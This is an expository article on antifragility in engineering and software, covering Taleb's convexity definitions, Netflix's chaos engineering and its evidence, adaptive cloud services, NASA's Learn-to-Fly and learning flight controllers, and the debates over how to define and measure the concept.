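# Antifragility in engineering, software and complex-systems research

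## What antifragility means in engineering

Antifragility is the property of benefiting from variability, shocks or errors, at least within some range. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, coined the word for his 2012 book *Antifragile* because, he argued, English had no real opposite of "fragile". In *The True Nature of Fragile Systems*, a 2013 talk at Stanford, Taleb used the example of a parcel to explain why "robust" and "solid", the words most people suggest, are not the opposite. A sender writes "fragile" on a box of glasses and leaves a box that can take knocks unlabelled, but the opposite of the box of glasses would be labelled "please mishandle".

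Engineers, software operators and complexity researchers soon borrowed the word, but with different meanings. Some mean gain from variability, where a system does better on average when its conditions vary than when they stay constant. Others mean improvement after shocks, where a system handles later shocks better because earlier ones changed it. Much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings.

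If an online shop loses one of its several servers on a busy afternoon, the effect depends on how the system is built and maintained. The shop is fragile if the remaining servers are overloaded by the extra work and two failures do far more than twice the damage of one. It is robust if it has enough spare capacity that customers notice nothing. It is resilient if it goes offline for a minute, moves the work to a standby machine and carries on as before. It is antifragile if the failure leads to an improvement. For example, the engineers might find out why the switch took a minute and fix the cause, so that the next failure takes the shop offline for only ten seconds.

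Authors disagree about whether resilient systems rank above robust ones. *Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, ranks resilient systems higher. *Antifragility as a complex system’s response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2023) reverses this order. The order matters little as long as each word describes a behaviour.

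### A convex response

Taleb defines antifragility by the shape of a system's response to stress. His 2013 letter to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, which replied to a review of his book, defined fragility as "an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor". Plotted against the stressor, a fragile response is concave, meaning that it curves downward and each further unit of stress does more harm than the one before. An antifragile response is convex. It curves upward, and random events bring it more benefit than harm. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a longer definition from Taleb that adds "for some range of variation". Engineers need that qualification because few real response curves bend the same way everywhere.

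Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, argue that breakable things that have survived must have concave responses, meaning that small shocks do them disproportionately less harm than large ones. A coffee cup takes thousands of tiny knocks for every serious one, and if harm were proportional to force, the tiny knocks would have broken it long ago. Metal fatigue follows the same pattern. Small repeated loads do crack aircraft parts, but the damage per cycle rises steeply with the size of the load.

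Taleb and Douady formally define fragility using the bad side of a probability distribution, with a centre Ω and a breaking level K below it. The average deviation below the centre is s, and ξ is the expected shortfall from outcomes worse than K, counting both how likely they are and how bad. Fragility at K is the derivative ∂ξ/∂s, the rate at which expected damage beyond the breaking level grows as the bad side of the distribution spreads out. The idea comes from finance, where "vega" is the sensitivity of an option's price to volatility. Taleb and Douady also prove that passing a random stressor through a function that is concave around the breaking level, and close to straight elsewhere, makes the outcome more fragile than the stressor.

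A payoff (the rule that gives how well a system does for each value of an input) is locally antifragile over a range from L to H only if its gains within that range grow at least in proportion to the spread of the input and its exposure on the losing side stays within a fixed bound. Because of the second condition, antifragility is not quite the mirror image of fragility. A response that is convex for gains and concave for losses counts as fragile in this classification. For example, a boiler that runs more efficiently when its pressure swings but occasionally explodes is not antifragile. Loose uses of the word tend to omit the limit on losses.

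### The up-and-down test

Taleb and Douady offer a test that doesn't require estimating the far tail of a distribution, which few engineers can do. For a payoff f, a usual input x and a change d, the test compares the average of f(x+d) and f(x−d) with f(x). If the average is higher, the system gains from variability of that size. If it is lower, the system loses, and if the two are equal, the variability makes no difference. The test is based on Jensen's inequality, the general result that the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function of the average.

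Let f(x) = x². A steady input of 10 gives 100. An input that alternates between 5 and 15 has the same mean, but it gives 25 half the time and 225 the other half, which averages 125, so variability adds 25. In general, the average of (x+d)² and (x−d)² is x² + d², so the gain is always d², and doubling the swing quadruples the gain.

In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a single server handles jobs one after another, and the average time a job spends waiting and being served is proportional to 1/(1−load), where load is the share of the server's capacity in use. A steady load of 0.5 gives a delay of 2. If the load instead alternates evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, long enough each time for the queue to settle, the average delay rises to 2.38, because the delay falls by only 0.57 in the quiet spells but rises by 1.33 in the busy ones. The average per job is higher still, about 2.76, because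 more jobs arrive in the busy spells. The effect of variation grows quickly near capacity. Around a mean load of 0.7, the same swing of 0.2 in either direction raises the average delay over time from 3.33 to 6.

The queue is fragile even though its delay curve is convex, like x², because delay is a cost. The test assumes that more of f is better, so the payoff here is minus the delay, which is concave. Any system with a convex cost is fragile for the same reason. Sontag (2024), in *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems*, includes this distinction between rewards and costs in the definition: a system is antifragile for a reward if its growth rate is a convex function of the input, and antifragile for a cost if that function is concave. Sontag gives the example of a tumour whose growth rate depends on the dose of a drug. If the curve is convex, the tumour grows faster under alternating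 high and low doses than under a constant dose with the same total, so varying the dose harms the patient.

Whether a system counts as fragile therefore depends on what is measured, as Axenie and colleagues also warn. Their example of a fragile response is a road junction in central London, where delay climbs ever more steeply as traffic increases. If the server is judged by jobs completed instead of delay, it is indifferent to variability, because as long as it keeps up with demand it finishes the same number of jobs whether the load is steady or alternating.

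Taleb and Douady apply the same arithmetic to airports by checking whether a 10 percent rise in traffic lengthens travel time more than a 10 percent fall shortens it. If the difference is large, they call the system "overoptimized". In another example, a government expects unemployment of 9 percent and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8 percent unemployment and 550 billion at 10 percent. The average of these two deficits is 312.5 billion, so a forecast that ignores the uncertainty is 112.5 billion too low. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Schmieder, Kinda and colleagues, including Taleb, 2012), an International Monetary Fund working paper, applies the heuristic to bank stress tests and public debt.

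The test is easy to run because it covers only one input at a time and one size of swing, and it assumes f is fixed. These simplifications also limit what it can show. For example, a system that gains from small swings may break under larger ones.

### Improvement after shocks

If a system improves after shocks, f changes over time. Each shock leaves a lasting effect on the system, which then responds better to the next one. This requires memory, since a system that returns exactly to its earlier state will respond exactly as it did before. It also requires a mechanism that turns the memory into a useful change, because a lasting effect can also be damage, such as a crack in a beam.

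Flowerday and colleagues write this as a difference. Let U(θ, s) be the performance of configuration θ under shock s, and let Φ be the change that follows the shock. The gain is

G = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s),

the performance of the changed system minus that of the original under the same shock. They add that the change must not merely fit the episode that prompted it: it has to help against that whole class of shocks.

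A system can have gain from variability without any improvement after shocks. Picture a gas-fired power station that runs only when the price of electricity is above its fuel cost of 50. At a steady price of 50 it earns nothing. If the price alternates between 30 and 70, it stands idle at 30 and earns 20 at 70, an average of 10. So it gains from variability, and it gains exactly as much from the thousandth swing as from the first. Nothing in it has learned anything. (The range matters here as well. Around a mean price of 100 the same swing would bring no gain, because the station would run the whole time.)

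Conversely, a system can improve after shocks and still fail the up-and-down test. Suppose the operators of the overloaded server study each surge and remove a bottleneck, raising its capacity from 1 to 1.2. The demand that used to cause a delay of 3.33 now causes a delay of 2. But variability still makes delays worse, because steady demand of 0.5 gives a delay of 1.43, while demand that alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 gives an average delay of 1.56.

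Flowerday and colleagues call a system antifragile only if it has both properties at once, which would rule out the power station and the server. This requirement is so demanding that the original configuration in their own numerical example fails it. That configuration has a concave response that loses 0.025 from variability. An adaptation produces a convex response that gains 0.017, but their definition computes both quantities for the configuration before adaptation. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), on systems of cooperating language models, makes a weaker link, treating a suitable response to stress as compatible with later improvement but not as improvement already achieved.

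A system can be adaptive without gaining from variability or improving after shocks. An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to what it meets while running. Many cloud services do this with an autoscaler, a program that starts extra servers when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls. If new servers take three minutes to start, the service performs poorly for three minutes in every surge. This would not happen under steady demand, so the service loses from variability. If the autoscaler always follows the same rule, the service does not improve after shocks either, because the hundredth surge causes the same three minutes of poor performance as the first. It would improve if it kept a record of past surges and used it to start servers earlier.

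A 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, made the same distinction. In the seminar's report, *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems* (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024), one working group described antifragility as higher-order adaptation, in which past events change the adaptation mechanism itself. Another group defined it as the ability of a system to "self-improve its resilience" while running, and pointed out that such a system need not be resilient. For example, a service that cuts its recovery time from ten hours to nine has improved but still recovers very slowly. A third group informally compared antifragility to the first derivative of resilience, and noted that each period under comparison must be long enough to contain a fair sample of disturbances.

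Researchers who use this meaning disagree about whether a system must improve by learning and about where the system ends. Vincenzo De Florio, a computer scientist at the University of Antwerp, made learning a condition in *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015). The Dagstuhl group that wrote of self-improvement deliberately left the word out so as not to exclude other mechanisms. The second disagreement matters more for interpreting the evidence. "Self-improve" suggests that the machine makes the change, but Flowerday and colleagues expect that in industrial plants the change will usually be a documented decision by engineers. The online shop in the opening example is antifragile only on this wider view, which counts its staff as part of the system.

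### Uptake from 2013

Software operators adopted the term early. In 2013 Ariel Tseitlin of Netflix used it for an organisation that causes failures in its own live service in order to improve it. In November of that year De Florio issued a call for papers, *ANTIFRAGILE 2014* (2013), for a workshop in Hasselt, Belgium, in June 2014. It set out three goals for computer systems: dependability, which concerns the quality of a system's services; resilience, which means that the system stays the same through faults and changes; and antifragility, which means that it could "get better". Kennie Jones of NASA presented *Engineering Antifragile Systems* (2014), which proposed antifragility as an aim of design. De Florio's own contribution, *Antifragility = Elasticity + Resilience + Machine Learning* (2014), offered the formula in its title only as a conjecture and a first step.

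Workshop participants described antifragility as improvement after shocks, and computer scientists have largely kept to that description. By 2018 the word had spread well beyond computer science. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2018) lists work on communications, infrastructure networks, aerospace, health care and cloud systems. Researchers who model traffic, robots and tumours have mostly stayed closer to Taleb's curves and based their measures on convexity. Ten years after Hasselt, the Dagstuhl participants put agreeing on terminology and definitions first on their list of remaining work.

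## Evidence from running systems: Netflix and chaos engineering

Netflix was deliberately breaking parts of its live service before Taleb's book appeared. Two of its cloud directors, Yury Izrailevsky and Ariel Tseitlin, described the practice in *The Netflix Simian Army*, published on Netflix's technical blog on 19 July 2011. They compared it to puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to check that the spare is inflated and practise fitting it before a tyre goes flat on the motorway at night. The post does not use the word "antifragile". Tseitlin adopted it two years later, in *The Antifragile Organization* (ACM Queue, 2013), to describe part of an existing practice that had not been designed to test Taleb's theory.

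### Chaos Monkey and its relatives

Netflix runs much of its service on servers rented from Amazon, any of which can disappear because of a power cut, a failed disk or a broken network link. Its engineers designed the service to survive such losses, but the design could have flaws. Tseitlin thought the analytical tools of the time were too weak to prove such a service correct. Tests that simulate failures in a separate environment prevent many problems, but he considered them insufficient too.

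*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), a later account by Netflix engineers, explains what such tests miss. Nobody can build a full copy of Netflix to test on, and any test copy would differ from the original in its settings and in how its simulated users behave. Many failures also come from interactions between programs that work well enough alone. In one example, a server slows down, and a program that depends on it stores requests in a queue with no size limit until it runs out of memory. In another, a service returns a temporary error, a cache wrongly stores it, and everyone who makes the same request afterwards gets the error too.

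Chaos Monkey, the first of Netflix's tools, shuts down servers at random. It first reads a registry of running services. Each service has a default probability of losing a server, and its owners can change that probability or opt out. Once an hour, the program selects servers at random according to these probabilities and shuts them down through Amazon's controls. It runs only in working hours, when engineers are there to deal with any problems. If the probability were 1 percent an hour, a service would have about a one in three chance of losing a server in a 40-hour week, so its engineers would have to expect it to happen.

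Latency Monkey adds delays to the messages between services to imitate a server that still responds, but slowly or with occasional errors. This kind of failure is harder to detect than the loss of a whole server, which is fairly easy to handle because a healthy server can replace it. Chaos Gorilla takes out an entire Amazon availability zone, which is roughly a data centre, by either cutting the zone's servers off from everything outside it or shutting them all down. In 2013 Netflix was still developing the system that would rebalance the load afterwards, so engineers ran Chaos Gorilla by hand and made it more aggressive with each run.

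Netflix introduced each tool in stages. Engineers ran it in a test environment and fixed whatever harmed the user's experience until nothing did. Then they switched it on in the live service, at first only for teams that opted in, and extended it more widely once many had opted in. Tseitlin also insists that fault injection stop during a real incident, because extra failures would further weaken the service, so any benefit Netflix gets from failures is limited to a certain range.

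For most of the article Tseitlin credits the tools with resilience. He keeps "antifragile" for a higher aim, a system that gets stronger with each failure, and the steps he lists under that heading concern people:

- Engineers operate the services they write, so the person whom a failure wakes at night is also the person who can change the code.
- After every failure they ask how they could have detected it sooner, how the system could withstand it better, and how they could cause it again on a regular basis.
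- Reviews are blameless, which leaves people less worried about mistakes and better able to learn from them.

This is improvement after shocks, with the staff counted as part of the system. The January 2013 Continuous Delivery blog post *On Antifragility in Systems and Organizational Architecture* also applied the word to both organisations and software. It repeated Taleb's warning that antifragility can be extremely costly.

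### From random failures to controlled experiments

Chaos Monkey exposes a service to a failure but doesn't compare the affected users with unaffected ones. Netflix engineers later added that comparison and called the resulting practice "chaos engineering". Basiri and colleagues define it as experimenting on a distributed system (computers working together over a network) "to build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production".

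An experiment begins with a measure of normal behaviour, the steady state. Netflix uses the number of videos that users start each second, which follows a regular daily pattern. The hypothesis is that this number will stay the same in a group of users exposed to a fault and in a control group. For example, engineers might disable the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching. Viewers in the exposed group should still be able to watch, though their videos will start from the beginning. If fewer of them start a video than in the control group, the engineers have found a weakness. Basiri and colleagues prefer such measures to internal ones like processor load, which can get worse without any user noticing. They also want experiments to run continuously, because Netflix changes its software hundreds of times a day and results soon become outdated.

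A chaos experiment always tests the hypothesis that the fault makes no difference. A system that passes is robust, or resilient if it had to switch to a fallback. The experiment isn't designed to detect a gain. Any improvement comes later, when engineers fix the weaknesses it exposed.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform Netflix built to run these experiments. In the paper's example, the platform sends a random 1 percent of users to a small copy of a service in which certain calls fail, and another 1 percent to an identical copy without the fault. Experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, and they stop automatically if too many users have problems. Together they may affect no more than 5 percent of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic out of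 a troubled region.

Few teams used the platform when they had to design their own experiments, so the central team built a second program to generate experiments automatically. It ranks the connections between services by importance and skips experiments that look unsafe, such as making a call fail when it has no fallback. This protects users, but the automated experiments therefore mostly test defences that engineers already believe work.

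More recent work still relies on experiments but puts more weight on safety and automation. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, published between 2019 and early 2024. They sorted the advice into ten concepts, compared with the Netflix engineers' four principles. One of the additions is containing the impact of an experiment. Some researchers avoid the risk to users by running the faults in simulators. Others want to choose faults more systematically. In *Revisiting*, Meiklejohn (2023) reports that systematic exploration is much more useful than asking people what could fail and designing experiments around their answers.

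*ChaosEater* (2025) automates the whole cycle with agents built on language models, for applications that run on Kubernetes, a common system for managing software in the cloud. Its prompts instruct an agent to define steady states one at a time, starting with the component most likely to run into trouble. Each steady state must be a measurable output, such as an error rate or the number of running copies of a program. The number of running copies is an internal measure, the kind the Netflix engineers kept out of their hypotheses.

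### The effect on outages

The experiments find real faults. In one case Basiri and colleagues describe, the platform added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call between services. The calling program's time limit was far too long, so waiting requests occupied all of its threads (the slots in which it handles work) and it began refusing new ones. The remedy was a shorter time limit. Other experiments showed that services their owners had thought optional were more important to the business than intended.

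It is much less clear whether users suffered fewer outages as a result. None of the Netflix accounts compares outage rates before and after the company adopted these methods, and the graphs of user activity in both later papers omit the vertical scale because the figures are proprietary. The 2017 paper describes Chaos Monkey as a success because all Netflix engineers now routinely design for the loss of a server, which is a valuable change in how they work but not a measurement of outages.

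Netflix also had serious failures of kinds it had not rehearsed. Casey Rosenthal, who managed its chaos engineering team, recounts one in *What Chaos Engineering Is (and Isn't)* (2021). On 24 December 2012, when Chaos Monkey had been running for well over a year, Amazon's load balancers failed and customers could not choose or start videos. Netflix responded with Chaos Kong, an exercise that simulates the loss of an Amazon region. This is the kind of learning Tseitlin had in mind, though Rosenthal gives no figures for how much less harm the next regional outage did.

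The 2019 paper reports a subtler problem that an experiment missed. The experiment had shown that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors, but in a later incident none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The platform could not simulate that kind of failure. Experiments can also miss faults that affect only a small group of users. If one user in a thousand has a certain brand of television and the fault stops all of those sets from playing, the total number of videos started falls by about 0.1 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise.

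Even a large fall in outages would be hard to attribute to fault injection, because Netflix was also building fallbacks into its services and spreading its systems across regions, and either change could reduce outages on its own. Some of the benefit did not need experiments. When the central team put every service's settings on one screen, it spotted several inconsistent time limits.

The control groups in the Netflix experiments show only whether a particular fault harms users today, so they do not solve this problem. To learn whether the practice prevents outages, a company would have to count incidents over the following months in services that undergo regular fault injection and in similar services that do not. Chaos Monkey creates two such groups by letting teams opt out, but teams with the least reliable services may be the most eager to do so. Another bias comes from who publishes,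 since 32 of the 50 sources that Fossati and colleagues reviewed came from vendors' websites. Fossati and colleagues also mention an analysis by Tucker and colleagues that used historical data to identify cases where chaos engineering could benefit a business. That analysis supports the business case, but it estimates possible savings rather than measuring a fall in outages.

### An adaptive service under test

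One academic experiment has before-and-after numbers, although it used a small purpose-built application. In *Towards antifragility of cloud systems*, Botros, Al-Qora'n and Al-Said Ahmad (2024) propose UNFRAGILE, a framework that combines fault injection, monitoring and adaptation. The adaptation can be an automatic adjustment or a change that engineers make to the code. They tried the framework on a program that fetches blog posts from a second program and serves them, with everything running on one rented machine.

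Each run lasted eight minutes and sent 100 requests every five seconds, or 9,600 in all. The injected fault was a delay between the two programs. The delay rose by 0.4 seconds every five seconds to a peak of 15 seconds, stayed there for 2.4 minutes and then fell back to zero. The team did ten baseline runs without the delay, and ten with it for each of three versions of the program.

In the first version, which Botros and colleagues call fragile, every request held a thread until the reply arrived. Open connections rose to 5,460, compared with a maximum of 98 in the baseline. Some requests took more than 70 seconds because they had to wait for a free thread as well as the injected delay. Most requests failed, and the program eventually crashed.

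They then rewrote the program so that waiting no longer blocked a thread, and made it abandon any call after 10 seconds. This "robust" version survived. Its slowest requests took 10 seconds and its connections peaked at about 2,800.

The version they call antifragile also limits how many calls the program may make at once, using a method from Netflix. Every two seconds, a controller checks the time within which 95 percent of recent calls finished. If that time is below one second, the controller raises the limit by one, and if it is above, it cuts the limit by 60 percent, though never below five calls. The program rejects requests beyond the limit. The limit dropped to five as the delay grew, then climbed again as the delay faded. The program's behaviour stayed close to the baseline throughout.

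Staying close to the baseline is a good result, but it shows robustness, and nothing suggests that the delays made the program perform better. Part of the improvement comes from turning readers away, since rejected requests avoid both the call to the slow program and the long wait. The number of blog posts delivered would be a fairer measure than delays and open connections.

Like an autoscaler that always follows the same rule, the controller doesn't learn from one slowdown to the next. The authors report very little variation across the ten runs, so the tenth slowdown apparently went much like the first.

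In this experiment, the program improved after shocks from one version to the next. The researchers exposed a weakness, changed the code and got better results when they repeated the same test. This is the learning Tseitlin describes, measured for one program and one kind of fault. Botros and colleagues acknowledge that a single case study may not be enough to generalise.

### The dispute over fault injection

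Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, goes furthest in linking fault injection to antifragility. In *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014), he writes that a system which injects faults into itself in production "is antifragile". He also counts software that changes its defences after each error or repairs its own code while running, but not fixed defences, which gain nothing from meeting more faults. Monperrus says explicitly that injected faults improve the system indirectly, through their effect on the people and processes around it. They force engineers to take error recovery seriously, give them grounds for confidence in it and teach them how the system behaves.

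Monperrus traces the idea to 1975, when Yau and Cheung proposed adding fake "ghost planes" to an air traffic control system and checking that they all landed safely.

Monperrus also applies the term "antifragile" to how teams work. Moving programmers between projects lowers productivity somewhat each time, but it keeps a project from collapsing because the only person who understood it left. He hypothesises that teams with antifragile habits are better at producing antifragile software, which is plausible but untested.

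Monperrus claims that a system "always improves" if it learns something from an error, but people and programs can learn the wrong thing. For example, a team that shortens a time limit after one incident may find that healthy but slow calls fail in the next. Botros and colleagues rely on the same claim when they treat adaptive fault tolerance as a route to antifragility. Monperrus also says that the harm from injected failures must be weighed against the gains, a condition enthusiasts tend to skip. He calls measuring this trade-off the key point of antifragile software engineering. Netflix's accounts describe many ways to limit the harm but never quantify the trade-off.

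Rosenthal rejects any link between chaos engineering and antifragility. *Chaos Engineering*, his 2020 book with Jones, another veteran of the Netflix team, lists antifragility under what chaos engineering is not. In his article, he argues that antifragility means adding chaos to a system in the hope that it will grow stronger, while chaos engineering shows operators the chaos already there. He also objects to Taleb's advice to add redundancy, because spare parts can create false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup seal, which was one reason NASA kept launching shuttles even though it knew the primary seals were being damaged.

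The Challenger example is a fair objection to treating redundancy as a cure-all. The contrast between adding chaos and revealing it is less convincing, because Chaos Monkey causes failures that would not otherwise have happened at that time. Rosenthal also criticizes antifragility for looking for weaknesses, which he considers less informative than studying what goes right, but the same article gives the common definition of chaos engineering as experiments that uncover weaknesses. He and Monperrus both think fault injection works by teaching engineers, but they disagree about whether to call that antifragility.

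Flowerday and colleagues are stricter, writing that "Stress alone is not evidence of gain." They call chaos engineering the verb and antifragility the noun, and their measure of gain requires a retest after the system has changed. A company could run Chaos Monkey for years without meeting that standard. They present Monperrus as also denying that injecting faults is enough, but his text supports them less than they suggest. Their standard is still close to what Tseitlin recommends, since his engineers ask after each failure how to cause it again regularly. To meet it, Netflix would only have to publish how its services handled the same fault before and after a repair.

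Flowerday and colleagues apply this rule to their own data. They analysed 14 successive attacks on a test rig for industrial control systems and found that later attacks tended to disturb the process less, a trend unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They do not conclude that the system improved with practice, because the later attacks may have been of a milder type and the data include no deliberate change to the rig that could explain an improvement.

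## The case for antifragility as a design aim

The case for antifragility begins with a criticism of requirements, the list of loads, speeds and other conditions that a design must handle. Engineers build a system to meet the list, and the system fails if something stresses it beyond those conditions. In the view of Jones, the NASA researcher who took part in the Hasselt workshop, work on resilience has only produced systems that are "less fragile". Jones wanted machines that learn while they operate, whereas Netflix's engineers learn from a failure and then repair the software themselves.

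Jones traces the problem to reductionism, the assumption that engineers who understand every part can predict the whole. A complex system's behaviour also depends on how its parts interact with one another and their surroundings, so a list written in advance will miss things. Jones therefore proposes systems that learn from experience, adapt to unforeseen events and grow stronger under stress, as muscles do with exercise.

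Nobody can list every condition an aircraft will meet, but Jones's further claim that designing to requirements produces fragile systems "by definition" doesn't follow. For example, a bridge built for 40 tonnes may sag only slightly more under 45. Learning systems have limits too, and they still need requirements, because somebody has to specify what counts as doing better.

### Adjustment, redundancy and repair

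Jones describes seven lines of research that follow this philosophy. One concerns jet engine casings, which contain huge numbers of Helmholtz resonators, small cavities that absorb sound. How well a resonator absorbs a given sound depends on its impedance, roughly its resistance to the incoming sound wave. In a conventional engine, all the resonators have the same fixed impedance, a compromise that isn't ideal for take-off, cruise or landing.

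Engineers have since built resonators with adjustable impedance. A central computer could set them from a table prepared in advance, but the table would cover only a limited number of conditions. In the doctoral dissertation *Biology-Inspired Approach for Communal Behavior in Massively Deployed Sensor Networks*, Jones (2008) proposed that each resonator instead measure the sound around it, share information with the others when necessary and adjust itself. Jones reported that this approach reduced noise more than the technology of the time.

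That is a gain over fixed resonators, not a gain from variability. Suppose a fixed lining removes 10 decibels in the conditions it was tuned for and 6 in conditions on either side, while a self-adjusting lining removes 10 in all of them. If conditions alternate between the two sides, the self-adjusting lining removes 4 decibels more than the fixed one, and the difference would be larger if conditions varied more. But the self-adjusting lining removes 10 decibels whether or not conditions vary, so it is robust. To improve after shocks, it would have to keep something from earlier flights that helped it on later ones, and Jones describes no such memory.

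The morphing wing is a similar case. An ordinary wing has a nearly fixed shape, which engineers optimise for a few expected conditions. That shape also fixes the balance between stability, which makes an aircraft safer, and agility. A wing made of materials that change shape could favour stability at one moment and agility at the next, so one aircraft could serve several kinds of mission. A system that can adjust in this way can sometimes gain from variability. The gas-fired power station gains from price swings because it can shut down when prices are low. A wing might gain from gusts if it drew more lift from rising air than it lost in sinking air, though Jones neither proposes nor measures such a gain.

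Jones's swarms are large groups of cheap, expendable vehicles with no central controller. Jones writes that a mission can succeed completely even if 80 percent of the vehicles fail. This is redundancy, which De Florio's workshop paper classes under "elasticity", where measures built in at the design stage mask faults without much reorganisation of the system. De Florio adds that this approach assumes the system and its environment are known and stable, which is the assumption Jones wants to abandon.

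A swarm can even be fragile near its limit. Suppose 100 drones search an area that 20 could cover. If the swarm loses 80 on every mission, it still searches the whole area. If it loses 70 on one mission and 90 on the next, the average loss is still 80, but it searches only half the area on the second mission, so its average coverage falls to 75 percent. Jones adds that swarms must learn from experience to be most effective. A swarm that learned could improve after shocks, but the 80 percent figure doesn't depend on learning.

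Self-healing materials repair their own damage, which makes them resilient. Jones then asks, "What if materials could grow in strength in response to stress", as muscles do. Such a material would improve after shocks and is the paper's closest match to Taleb's idea, but Jones raises it only as a question, and the paper reports no measured gain from stress.

### Learning to fly

Learn-to-Fly, another of Jones's examples, fits the second meaning of antifragility better, and NASA has since tested it in flight. Engineers normally use wind tunnels and computer simulations to work out how an aircraft responds to its controls, and then design the control system. In Learn-to-Fly, the aircraft does much of this work while flying. *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, explains that the onboard computer makes small test movements of the control surfaces, measures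 how the aircraft responds and builds a mathematical model of its aerodynamics. The computer takes in new data 50 times a second and revises the model five times a second. The control system uses the model to adjust itself.

Snyder and colleagues distinguish adaptive control, which has no memory, from learning control, which adapts and has memory. In Learn-to-Fly, the memory is a compact table of numbers that summarises all the flight data so far.

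The team made 13 test flights with two kinds of aircraft. One was a radio-controlled racing plane that the engineers could make unstable through a hidden feedback loop. In the hardest test, a human pilot could barely control the plane with the stick pushed almost as far as it would go. The automatic system began with a wrong model, based on a different aircraft of similar size, and the plane pitched up and down sharply. Within seconds the system had detected the instability, and it then brought the plane into smooth, level flight.

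The system clearly learned from a disturbance, but it is less certain that it handled later disturbances better. When the team repeated the test, they saw "similar results". In a separate test with a disturbed roll axis, the plane again needed a few oscillations to settle on the second attempt. If the system had improved after the first shock and kept what it learned, it should have settled faster.

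The team released the other aircraft, an unpowered glider, from a tethered balloon. Both flights failed. On the first, the controller immediately commanded the nose up, the tail hit the balloon's support structure and broke, and the glider spiralled to the ground. On the second, the glider had to turn before it had learned to control itself and went into a stalled spiral. A faulty altimeter then triggered a landing mode that held the nose up and kept the glider stalled. The system could have learned from these shocks only if it had survived long enough.

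The flights also exposed a conflict within the idea of antifragility. To learn, the computer needs data on how the aircraft responds to disturbances, but a good controller suppresses them. Snyder and colleagues write that the two objectives are "at odds with each other". A machine that learns from stress may therefore have to perform worse now to perform better later. Netflix faces the same trade-off when it breaks its own servers.

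Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands have since tested learning controllers on a full-sized aircraft. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 trials on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet, in 2022 and 2023. The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and learned to follow commands to pitch or roll. In the first ten trials, it learned in separate stages and met the design specification five times. In the other 11, it kept learning throughout and met the specification every time, including with the landing gear down and with the flaps extended.

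The record improved from the first campaign to the second after the engineers changed the learning method and worked out how long the learning stages needed to be. The team erased everything the controller had learned after each trial, so its memory could not have caused the improvement. As at Netflix, the system improved from one test to the next only if the engineers are counted as part of it.

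### A simulation built to be antifragile

Flight tests can't easily show whether antifragility is worth pursuing in a company or an economy, where the shocks that matter most are rare. In *Antifragility as a design criterion for modelling dynamic systems*, de Bruijn, Größler and Videira (2020) used simulation instead. They work in system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation or economy as quantities that build up, drain away and influence one another through feedback. According to the paper's abstract, they built a model from an extensive literature review, showed that it was antifragile and compared it with a robust version. The antifragile version did better in an environment with rare, high-impact events, as the theory predicted. The abstract doesn't describe the model's structure or give any figures.

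A model of this kind can prove that the idea is coherent by giving one set of rules under which an antifragile system beats a robust one. It can also show what such a system would need, but not that real organisations follow those rules. The researchers built one version to benefit from shocks, so its success when shocks arrive is partly a result of that design.

The result of such a comparison can depend heavily on the shock frequency the modeller chooses. Suppose a robust firm earns 10 every year. An antifragile firm spends 1 a year on keeping its options open, so it earns 9 in a normal year but 29 in a year with a shock. The antifragile firm averages 11 a year if shocks come once in ten years, but only 9.4 if they come once in fifty. The break-even point is one shock in twenty years, and nobody knows the frequency of rare events well enough to be sure which side of that point they are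 on.

De Bruijn and colleagues themselves conclude that antifragility "should not and cannot always be attained", and that modellers should assess at the start of a project whether it is feasible. Making a system antifragile means changing the policies of the people who run it, and eventually how those people think, which is difficult.

Größler soon added another qualification in *A managerial operationalization of antifragility and its consequences in supply chains* (2020): antifragility can lose its clear advantage in highly dynamic situations, possibly because a firm still adjusting to one shock is badly placed to handle the next. The article defines antifragility as recovering to a higher level of performance than before the shock. A firm could meet this definition by ending up richer after a crisis that ruined its competitor, yet be no better prepared for the next crisis. Van Daalen's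 published comment, *On the meaning and operationalization of antifragility*, discussed the definition and how Größler had put it into practice.

### Antifragility as a form of dependability

Jones presents antifragility as a break with established engineering. In *A conceptual and architectural characterization of antifragile systems* (2024), Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin instead try to fit it into the existing theory of dependability, which concerns whether users can justifiably trust a computer system. That theory already covers reliability, availability and safety, and Grassi and colleagues propose adding antifragility.

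Their definition depends on what engineers know. Suppose the engineers of a computer network believe that malware spreads only between machines of the same type, and then discover that it can cross between types. The network itself has not changed, but they now have less reason to trust it, and they may release a new version. Grassi and colleagues call such a discovery a knowledge change. Let R be the requirements, Mᵢ the engineers' knowledge when version i is released, and Q the resulting degree of trust. A system is antifragile if, over a series of versions prompted by knowledge changes,

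Q_R(Mᵢ) ≤ Q_R(Mᵢ₊₁),

so that trust never falls from one version to the next.

The requirements must stay the same throughout, or the two sides would measure different things. Jones blames fixed requirements for fragility, but without them we couldn't tell whether a system had improved.

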